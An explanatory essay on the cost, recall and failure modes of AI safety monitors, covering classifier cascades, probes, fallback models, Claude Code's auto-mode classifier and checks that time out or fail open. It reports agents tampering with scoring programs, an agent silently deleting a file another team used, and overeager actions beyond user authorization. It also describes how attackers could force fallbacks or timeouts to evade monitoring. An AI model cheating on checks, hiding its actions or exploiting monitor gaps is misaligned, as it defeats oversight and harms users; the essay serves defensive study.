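Smaller models are often less safe than larger ones from the same family. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of random changes to harmful prompts, found that the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 was 23.2% less safe on average than the 1.5-billion version. It also found that model size affected safety more than quantization did.

Current commercial models are harder to compare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs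 and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

The 54.8-point gap may reflect model size, since Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. But the two models also come from different generations, and Google may have changed the training data, the rewards and the safety methods in between. Comparing only these two models can't show how much of the gap comes from size and how much from generation. Separating the two effects would take a small and a large model from each generation.

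Comparisons within a generation show smaller gaps. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, 10.6 points more than Neon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Sol was also slightly easier to jailbreak into helping with chemical weapons (2.3% of attempts against 1.4%) and biological weapons (3.3% against 2.9%). These gaps suggest that much of the difference between Flash and Neon comes from something other than size. The evidence is inconclusive, because Gray Swan does not list the models' sizes and these pairs may be closer in size than Flash and Neon are. System cards, in which developers report their safety tests, could help if they gave separate results for each model. OpenAI covers Astra and Sol in a single card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

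### Weaker models as a safeguard

A developer may also send a request to a weaker model as a safety measure. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to a model of the same class because of its hacking ability.

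Expected harm depends on how often a model complies and on how much its help is worth to the person asking:

expected harm = chance of complying × harm done by the help.

Suppose a strong model complies with 2% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and its help does 100 units of harm each time. A weaker fallback model complies with 10%, but its help does only 5 units. The expected harm per attempt is 2 units for the strong model and 0.5 for the weaker one. Switching to the weaker model reduces expected harm as long as its help does less than a fifth as much damage as the strong model's.

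That condition probably holds for tasks near the limit of what the strongest models can do, such as finding a new flaw in well-defended software. It fails for writing a threatening letter, which a small model can do almost as well as a large one. It may also fail for agents, since a weaker agent can do damage by misunderstanding its task.

False alarms also do less harm when flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. A security engineer whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though a worse one. The developer can therefore set the classifier to flag more requests and miss fewer dangerous ones. The strong model still receives the dangerous requests that the classifier misses, so it must reliably refuse them itself.

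### When users get a model that nobody tested

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models developers evaluated, as Kaya points out, and third parties often make them. The developer's published safety results are therefore for a model those users never run. A hosted service has the same problem if it tests only its main model but sends part of its traffic to another.

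An untested fallback can produce a large share of a system's unsafe responses even if it answers few requests. Suppose the main model handles 95% of harmful requests and gives unsafe responses to 2% of them, while the fallback handles the other 5% and gives unsafe responses to 20%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, and the fallback produces about a third of the unsafe responses. During a traffic peak, the fallback's share of requests could rise well above 5%. An attacker who knows that a usage limit triggers the switch could use up the allowance on purpose to reach the fallback.

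Ordinary quality checks may not reveal a difference in safety. Halving the usual rounding error in Kaya's Llama model barely changed how well it predicted ordinary text, but the model complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often. Comparing individual answers, on the other hand, can exaggerate the difference. The 8-bit copies changed the safety verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate did not change significantly because some responses became safer and others less safe. Testers therefore need to give both versions the same large set of prompts and compare the overall rates.

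Kadadekar suggests a quick first check, based mainly on how much the opening words of a model's refusals have changed. Models that refused less but kept their quality tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The check flagged all ten builds whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points with little or no loss of quality, and cleared 23 of the other 35. Kadadekar set the threshold on these same builds, so the check may do worse on new ones, and a flagged build still needs a full safety test.

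A safety case should therefore list every model and build that can answer, with separate test results for each. The service also needs to log which one produced each response. Without that log, investigators cannot tell whether a harmful answer came from the tested model or a substitute.

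## Cheap monitors that decide when to call expensive ones

Even a well-tested model sometimes helps with something dangerous, which is why many operators add a monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that using a second, similarly capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of a service.

Monitoring an agent can take even more compute. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) divides a monitor's compute use into the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. A monitor that judges each message separately reads everything once. If it rereads the whole history before every judgment, the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the task's length. For an agent that takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each, that is about 2.5 million tokens instead of 50,000. Letting the monitor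 reason before each verdict multiplies the tokens it writes by 10 to 100.

A *cascade* avoids most of this cost. A cheap classifier checks every case and passes only some of them to a stronger, costlier monitor.

### The cost and recall of a cascade

If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂ and the escalation rate (the share of cases the first stage passes on) is *e*, the average cost per case is

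*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

If the first check costs 1 unit, the second costs 20, and 10% of cases are escalated, the average cost is 3 units per case, compared with 20 for running the second check on every case. The cascade saves money only if the first check settles more than *c*₁/*c*₂ of cases, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the first and second checks. Here that threshold is 5%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) derives the same condition for cascades of question-answering models and warns that a cascade that meets it at launch may stop meeting it as traffic changes.

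Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that a monitor flags. A cascade flags a harmful case only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it, so

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the share of harmful cases that the first stage escalates and *r*₂ is the share of those that the second stage flags. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the cascade's recall is 0.855. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, the second stage receives 950 and flags 855. A perfect second stage would raise the recall to 0.95 but no higher, because 50 cases never reach it.

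The second stage is meant to remove false alarms. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the first stage wrongly escalates 10% of the harmless ones. The second stage then receives about a million harmless requests, so almost all escalations are false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of those harmless requests, 5,000 false alarms remain alongside the 855 correct flags.

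Two-stage monitoring works only if the two stages make different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, notes that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. The second prompt then adds delay without removing the first one's false alarms.

The second stage can also clear harmful cases that the first stage caught. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a monitor on 10,007 commands from software agents. A small classifier took about 4 ms and flagged every malicious command, but also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. Having a language model judge the flagged commands reduced false alarms to 1.73%, at 520 ms per call. When a smaller language model did the judging, it cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged. All the malicious commands were copies of one command in different conversations, so the classifier's perfect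 recall is weak evidence that it would catch other attacks.

A weak first stage usually does more damage. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, the stronger monitor was Jev, the fast decision model that Wang and colleagues used to finish other models' reasoning. Screening ten million requests a day with Jev would cost about $93,000 a year. To save money, the study placed cheaper filters in front of Jev that forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic. By itself, Jev flagged 99% of one family of attacks missing from its training data. That figure fell to 19% behind a filter based on short text patterns and to 79% behind a small language model. Hand-written rules were the best filter for these attacks, keeping the figure at 97%, but the cascade with those rules flagged only 29% of attempts to get around a login.

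*WebOverlay* (2026) found the same problem in a task unrelated to AI safety, detecting pop-ups that cover web pages. Halving the traffic to the stronger model caused the system to miss about a third of the real pop-ups. *WebOverlay* recommends running the stronger model on every page where a miss matters, and using the cascade only during peaks in load.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of monitors, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what its models may help with. The classifiers mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

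Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how they reduced both costs. The earlier design judged prompts and responses separately. They replaced it with a single classifier that reads each response together with its prompt, which was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, at about a third of the second stage's cost, and set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average cost is

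1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the remaining compute, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Even a second stage that used no compute would save less than a quarter of that total, so further savings had to come mainly from the first stage.

The intermediate system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade and other changes, less than the 2.3 the formula predicts. The formula's inputs are approximate, and the escalated conversations may have been longer than average.

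In the final system, the first stage is a probe that reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. The probe scores the conversation as the model writes and averages over recent tokens, so one odd token does not trigger it. When the average passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

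The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the intermediate system's 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

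Anthropic tested each system's robustness by inviting people to look for ways around it. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as those of a model with no safeguards.

| System | Compute, relative to earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
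|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a newer build of the earlier design, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% above. The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single successful attempt. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 successes on average, and one or none almost half the time. The tests also covered different guarded models, and some of the questions and payments changed. The results are reasonable evidence that an eightfold cut in compute did no obvious harm, but they do not establish that the system that uses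 less compute is safer.

No tester in the program found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most forbidden questions) for the two-classifier version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A low success rate among paid testers is therefore a poor guide to what a determined expert can do.

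The final system is strong partly because it combines two different kinds of monitor. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the larger external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone, at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. According to *Exstill* (2026), a review of current safeguards, a company that builds on another provider's model usually can't do this because it has no access to the activations that a probe reads.

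### Escalating the uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe escalates whatever looks suspicious. A first stage can instead clear or flag the obvious cases itself and escalate only the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues tested this with a probe that looks for prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that request help with cyberattacks. Their cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. It sends prompts that score in between to a language model. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini services.

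Escalating about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the error bars were wide and most overlapped. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, escalating 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The two figures may therefore come from different thresholds, or the escalated prompts may have been shorter than average. Prompts in the tests ranged from short questions to about a million tokens, so *e* in the cost formula should be the escalated prompts' share of the total checking cost, not their share of prompts.

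Prompt length also affected recall. The simplest probe, which averages over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, probably because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part in the average. An operator who tested this probe only on short prompts would not have discovered the problem. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, which looks for the highest average over any short stretch of text, missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones. On requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

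*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses probes on Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model found 55%, so neither is good enough to work alone. As a first stage, however, the probe could use a looser threshold, at which it wrongly flags 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations but finds many more of the high-stakes ones.

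McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by the probe's score, sent those in the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. This was typically as accurate as using the language model alone and took a half to a third of the compute. They also found that single words could cause errors in the probe's ratings. For example, it rated a question about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

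Oldfield, Torr and colleagues built a cascade inside a single probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025). An ordinary linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Their version stops there if the resulting probability is clearly high or low. Otherwise it adds terms for pairs of activations, then for groups of three, and so on until it is confident or has no terms left. On average, this took only slightly more computation than a linear probe and was about as accurate as always using every term. The method needs no second model, but it still can't correct mistakes that the first, linear stage makes confidently.

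### How the margin sets the escalation rate

The width of the uncertain range determines how many cases a cascade escalates. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, placed a cheap classifier that runs on an ordinary processor in front of a small neural network on a GPU. The cheap classifier gives each prompt a score *s*, its estimate of the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. The system escalates the prompt when

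0.5 − δ ≤ *s* ≤ 0.5 + δ.

With a margin δ of 0.15, the monitor escalates cases that score from 0.35 to 0.65. On prompts with deliberately altered spelling, a margin of 0.05 escalated 3.6% of cases, 0.15 escalated 11.3%, and 0.35 escalated 34.4%. An operator can therefore choose a margin to fit a compute budget, but the same margin will produce a different escalation rate when the traffic changes.

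A wider margin helps only if the wrong scores are near the middle. The first-stage classifier relied on word frequencies and often gave low scores to attacks with unfamiliar wording. On its own, it missed 2,307 of 3,196 attacks from sources it had not seen in training. With a margin of 0.15, escalation to the neural network recovered 397 of these, leaving 1,910 missed, or 60% of all the attacks. The network caught 97.5% of the same attacks when it saw all of them, so most of the remaining misses were attacks that the first stage had scored too low to escalate.

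### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

Uncertainty has another weakness as a rule for escalation. The first stage may be unsure about a case that the second stage would also get wrong, so the extra check uses compute without helping. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, try to predict when the second stage, which they call the expert, will help. They define the value of asking the expert as

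*v* = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label.

In one example, the probe correctly rated a hospital scan report as low-stakes, while the expert rated it high-stakes with near certainty. The value *v* was −0.95, because calling the expert would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The correct label is unknown during use, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict *v* from the model's activations. The system calls the expert when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

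They choose the threshold in a way that gives a statistical guarantee. To limit expert calls to 30% of cases, for example, they proceed as follows:

1. They list possible thresholds, starting with those that escalate the fewest cases.
2. For each one, they count the escalations in a set of calibration cases and test whether the true rate could plausibly still exceed 30%.
3. They stop at the first threshold that fails the test.
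4. Among the thresholds that passed, they choose the one with the best accuracy on separate data.

With 200 calibration cases and a permitted failure chance of 10%, a threshold passes only if it escalates at most 51 of them (25.5%). This is below the 30% limit to allow for chance variation in the sample. When Pona and colleagues repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of their data, the escalation rate exceeded the limit in 3% to 4% of trials.

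The method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy and then minimize expert calls, but it does not guarantee limits on both the error rate and the number of calls at once. When Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy, again with a permitted failure chance of 10%, the system fell short in 5.6% of trials. Accepting any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data fell short in 43.6% of trials. The method with the guarantee called the expert in 45.2% of cases, compared with 20.8% without it. It also found no acceptable threshold in 34% of trials, in which case an operator would have to improve one of the monitors, collect more data or accept a weaker target.

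The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can break that assumption by changing tactics. It also covers accuracy on test sets in which half the cases were high-stakes. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. An operator could apply the same procedure to the share of harmful cases missed, but would need a large set of realistic harmful examples to calibrate it.

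Predicting how much a call to the expert will help saves compute that a fixed quota would waste. When the expert was usually worse than the probe, Pona and colleagues' system escalated about 35% of cases, though its budget allowed 80%, and was more accurate than a system that used the whole budget.

### The two-stage check in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a classifier handles most of the approvals that users would otherwise give by hand. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

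Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks only some of an agent's actions. Read-only actions run without a check, as do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

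The classifier first writes a single token that means block or allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the token is "allow", the action proceeds. If it is "block", the same model reads the same input again and reasons before giving a final verdict. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the computation from reading the first, and most of the additional time goes into writing the reasoning.

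| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting remote copies of code after a vague request to clean up. For these actions, the first stage's recall is 93.4% and the cascade's is 83%, so the second stage's recall on the cases it receives is 0.83/0.934, or about 89%. The same calculation gives 96% for data leaks. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but wrongly clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

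Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. More reasoning does not necessarily correct that mistake, since it can also produce a justification for allowing the action. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, nine of which were misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

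Accepting more misses made auto mode practical. The first stage alone would block an average of 8.5 out of every 100 harmless actions the classifier checks, while both stages together would block 0.4. A mistaken block doesn't necessarily end the task, because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

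The rules that let some actions skip the classifier also act as a first stage, and the classifier cannot correct their mistakes. If a fifth of dangerous actions were edits inside the project, the whole system's recall would be at most 0.8 × 0.83, or about 66%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 tasks in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of them were file edits that skipped the classifier. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use, but the test shows that a classifier's own error rates can make the full system look safer than it is.

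### Whether cascades remove the tradeoff

Anthropic's final classifier system uses far less compute than its predecessors and refuses few harmless requests, and testers found no sign that it was easier to break. Results like this suggest that operators can often reduce the average compute used for monitoring without making it less effective. Kramár and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both found that a cascade can be more accurate than its high-compute stage alone, because the low-compute stage adds information of its own.

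Latency is harder to improve. If the two checks take *t*₁ and *t*₂, the average delay is *t*₁ + *e* × *t*₂, but an escalated case waits for *t*₁ + *t*₂, longer than if the strong monitor had checked it directly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an extreme example from computer security. Simple detectors processed 422,509 events a day at 11 microseconds each and combined the suspicious ones into 85 alerts for a language model, which took up to 6.1 seconds for each. Averaged over all events, the language model added about 1.2 ms. The 6.1-second delays affected only one event in 5,000, so even the 99.9th percentile would not include them. The system avoided the delay where it would matter most by letting 21 rare, severe signals a day skip the language model.

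A service that blocks each response until its check finishes needs to measure the delay of escalated cases separately, because these cases look the most dangerous or uncertain and are also the most likely to exceed a time limit. The delay also depends on load. If the escalation rate rises from 5% to 10% during an attack or a news event, the second stage receives twice as much work, and a queue may form unless the operator has spare capacity.

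A cascade can also save money without saving time. The cheap classifier that Majhi and colleagues used cost $2.77 per million requests and took 49 ms per request, while the neural network cost $6.80 and took 24 ms. On familiar kinds of prompts, the cascade averaged 33 ms, slower than sending everything to the network.

However good the strong monitor is, the system still misses any harmful request that the first stage clears, because the strong monitor never checks it. Lowering the first stage's threshold reduces these misses but raises the escalation rate, so the operator still has to trade compute against recall. Combining different kinds of monitor improves that tradeoff but does not remove it.

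First-stage misses are also hard to count. An operator can send a random sample of cleared requests to the strong monitor, but harmful ones are rare. In the earlier example of ten million requests a day, the first stage clears about nine million, of which 50 are harmful, or one in 180,000. A random sample of 100,000 would probably contain no harmful requests. To measure the first stage's recall, the operator needs a separate set of known attacks, including long prompts and unfamiliar wording, and has to run all of them through the first stage.

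## Safety checks that run out of time

A monitor can miss a harmful request because it doesn't finish in time. It may use up its tokens before it gives a verdict, wait too long in a queue, or finish after the system has released the output. The surrounding software then has to act without a verdict.

### Monitors cut off before a verdict

If a monitor is a reasoning model, its token cap has to cover its reasoning as well as its verdict. The verdict is often a single word or number, so an operator may wrongly think a very low cap is enough.

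*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested three reasoning models as monitors: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1, replying with only a number. Half of the prompts were harmless. The other half were adversarial prompts, which consisted of a harmful request followed by a string of characters that a program had optimized to fool a safety classifier.

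With a cap of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score, because they used all the tokens on hidden reasoning and their replies were empty. With a cap of 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini scored every prompt and Gemini scored 99 of them, and the scores separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly.

Software that reads an empty reply as "safe" would pass every request at the lower cap, with no error message to reveal the problem. Leong's own software read empty replies as the highest possible risk, so several models at first appeared to rate everything as dangerous. The "safe" default is hypothetical, and Leong has no data on how often operators set caps this low, so the experiment doesn't show how many deployed monitors fail silently.

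At caps between these two, the result depends on the input. For o3 at low reasoning effort, Leong fitted the curve

share of valid scores = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *T*₅₀))),

where *T* is the cap, *T*₅₀ is the cap at which half of the replies contain a valid score, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. For harmless prompts, *T*₅₀ was 46 tokens and *k* was 0.173. For the adversarial ones, *T*₅₀ was 117 tokens and *k* was 0.047. Getting valid scores 90% of the time would take about 59 tokens for harmless prompts and 164 for adversarial ones.

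A cap of 80 tokens would look fine in a test on ordinary traffic, because the fitted curve predicts valid scores for more than 99% of harmless prompts. At the same cap, Leong measured valid scores for only 13% of adversarial prompts. The experiment cannot separate the effect of harmful content from that of the added string or the prompt's length, so a long harmless prompt might fail just as often. It also covers only one model and small sets of prompts.

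If these rates held in use and one request in 1,000 were harmful, every 1,000 requests would produce about 3.7 empty replies, 0.9 of them from harmful requests. Harmful requests would then account for nearly a quarter of empty replies, compared with 0.1% of all requests. An empty reply would be a good reason to repeat the check with a larger cap, which would add little overhead because so few requests would need it.

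### How much reasoning a guard needs

An operator can instead use a guard model, a model trained specifically to classify prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason at different lengths. DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of why each example was harmful or harmless, averaging about 300 tokens, then condensed them. The one-sentence versions averaged 15 tokens.

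The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful). A perfect guard scores 1.

| Training | Reasoning when used | F1, standard safety tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One-sentence explanations | about 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full explanations | about 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 |
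| Half labels, half explanations | off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Half labels, half explanations | on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, 15 tokens of reasoning worked as well as 300. At 50 tokens per second, that cuts the reasoning time from 6 seconds to 0.3. The guard trained on both labels and explanations did at least as well with reasoning switched off, so a guard may benefit from learning explanations even if it does not write them out.

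Longer reasoning helped more with custom policies, which the guard reads at the time of use and may not have seen in training. The 300-token version beat the 15-token version on only one of the two tests, scoring 0.882 against 0.837. That test changes the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. Both versions scored 0.876 on the other test. A short budget therefore seems enough for a policy the guard already knows, but an operator who writes unusual rules should also test longer budgets.

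Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, removed the written reasoning altogether. Their guard, CoLaGuard, first learns to write its reasoning in steps. Training then replaces those steps one by one with latent steps, in which the model uses its internal state as its next input instead of writing a word. The trained guard takes six latent steps before giving its verdict.

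CoLaGuard was 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, and used 22.4 times fewer tokens. With that speedup, a check that took 4.4 seconds would take about a third of a second. On five tests of harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter CoLaGuard had an average F1 of 84.2 out of 100, compared with 84.4 for GuardReasoner of the same size and 79.9 for Llama Guard 3, which does not reason. CoLaGuard scored 3.5 points below GuardReasoner on one test and 1.7 points above it on another.

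CoLaGuard's running time is also more predictable because it takes a fixed number of steps. It cannot use up its budget on an unusually long chain of reasoning, as o3 did. But it leaves no explanation for an investigator to read. Tests on single prompts and responses also do not establish that six steps are enough to judge a long agent task.

These results are compatible with Leong's. The guard that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on one-sentence explanations had learned to finish quickly, like the math models trained to write shorter chains, but o3 had not. An operator who needs a fast check should therefore choose a guard trained to be brief.

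### Timeouts under load

Even a fast check can miss its time limit if it has to wait for others. The simplest model of this is a queue with random arrivals and one server. Requests arrive at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the server can complete *μ* checks per second on average, with checking times that vary randomly around the mean (an exponential distribution). If *λ* is smaller than *μ*, the share of requests that take longer than *t* seconds, including the wait, is

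e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*).

Suppose the server can complete 10 checks per second and the timeout is 2 seconds.

| Arrivals per second | Average time, including the wait | Checks that miss the timeout | Missed checks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.005% | about 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 1.8% | about 530 |
| 9 | 1 s | 13.5% | about 4,400 |
| 9.5 | 2 s | 36.8% | about 12,600 |

At 9 arrivals per second, the server still has spare capacity and the average check takes half the permitted time, but about one check in seven would time out. An operator who watched only spare capacity and average time would not notice the problem. Traffic has less than doubled since the first row, while the share of checks that time out has grown by a factor of about 3,000.

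Slower checks have the same effect as heavier traffic, because the fraction of checks that time out depends only on the difference between the server's capacity *μ* and the arrival rate *λ*. If longer inputs reduced capacity from 10 checks per second to 6, then 13.5% of checks would time out at just 5 arrivals per second. An attacker could therefore cause timeouts by sending many requests, or fewer requests that each take a long time to check.

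The formula no longer applies once arrivals exceed capacity. At 12 arrivals per second, the queue grows by two requests every second. After ten seconds, about 20 requests are waiting, which take two seconds to process. Nearly every later check then times out until traffic falls.

Automatic retries can overload a busy server. If 9 checks arrive per second, retrying each one that times out would add about 1.2 requests per second, for a total of 10.2. The server could not keep up, so more checks would time out and cause more retries. Waiting longer between retries helps with a short burst of traffic but not with a lasting overload.

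Real services have many servers and often process requests in batches, which usually shortens the wait, but their traffic also comes in bursts, which lengthens it. The exact percentages will therefore differ, but delays also rise steeply near capacity in more realistic models. In this example, doubling the speed of the check would nearly eliminate timeouts at 9 arrivals per second. Extending the timeout to 10 seconds on the same server would bring the share of checks that time out back to 0.005%, if whatever depends on the check can wait that long.

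### When an unfinished check counts as a pass

Some widely used services fail open by default. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The application receives status code 200, which indicates success, and the only sign of the problem is an error object in the response's filter results. Microsoft describes the same behavior for models in its Foundry service.

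An application that reads only the status code and the text would show an unfiltered answer like any other. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object, and a developer can make the application fail closed by discarding any response that contains one. Returning the answer unfiltered is a reasonable default for many chat services, because the model may still refuse harmful requests and a filter outage would otherwise stop every customer's application. But a developer who doesn't know about this default may assume that the filter has checked every answer.

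Timeouts reduce the recall of a system that fails open to

share of harmful cases whose check finishes × recall on those cases.

If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful cases it finishes checking and 13.5% of checks time out, it catches about 78% of all harmful cases (0.865 × 0.90), assuming harmful and harmless cases time out equally often. With o3 capped at 80 tokens, only 13% of the adversarial prompts received a score, so even a monitor whose scores were always right could have caught at most 13% of them.

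A configuration mistake can have the same effect as a timeout. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Guardrails, a library that adds safety checks to language model calls, explains that by default the library treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing, and gives an invalid model name as an example. A developer who mistyped the name could therefore deploy a check that never runs and lets every request through.

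The library calls this default "fail-safe mode" and the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure mode". In most engineering, a fail-safe device moves to a safe state when it breaks, so a developer could easily choose the default thinking it blocks unchecked requests.

### When an unfinished check blocks the system

Claude Code's auto mode fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, it blocks an action if the classifier is overloaded or returns a reply that the software can't interpret. An empty reply therefore doesn't count as "safe". If the conversation is too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action, or ends the run if there is no user to ask.

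Meanwhile, the agent can continue with the file reads and local edits that skip the classifier. A blocked coding action usually causes only a delay, and Anthropic notes that Claude usually retries on its own.

Failing closed can do more damage when the whole service depends on the check. In the queue example, a service that failed closed would turn away 13.5% of its users at 9 arrivals per second, nearly all of them with harmless requests. If the check stopped working altogether, the service would too. Suppose the main model and the check are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The service then works only when both do, or 99.8% of the time, so its expected downtime in a 30-day month rises from about 43 minutes to 86.

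An outage can also be a safety problem. A person in crisis may lose access to a support service. An agent that has shut down an old server may be unable to get permission to start the new one. An attacker who could not get harmful output might still shut the service down by flooding the check with requests.

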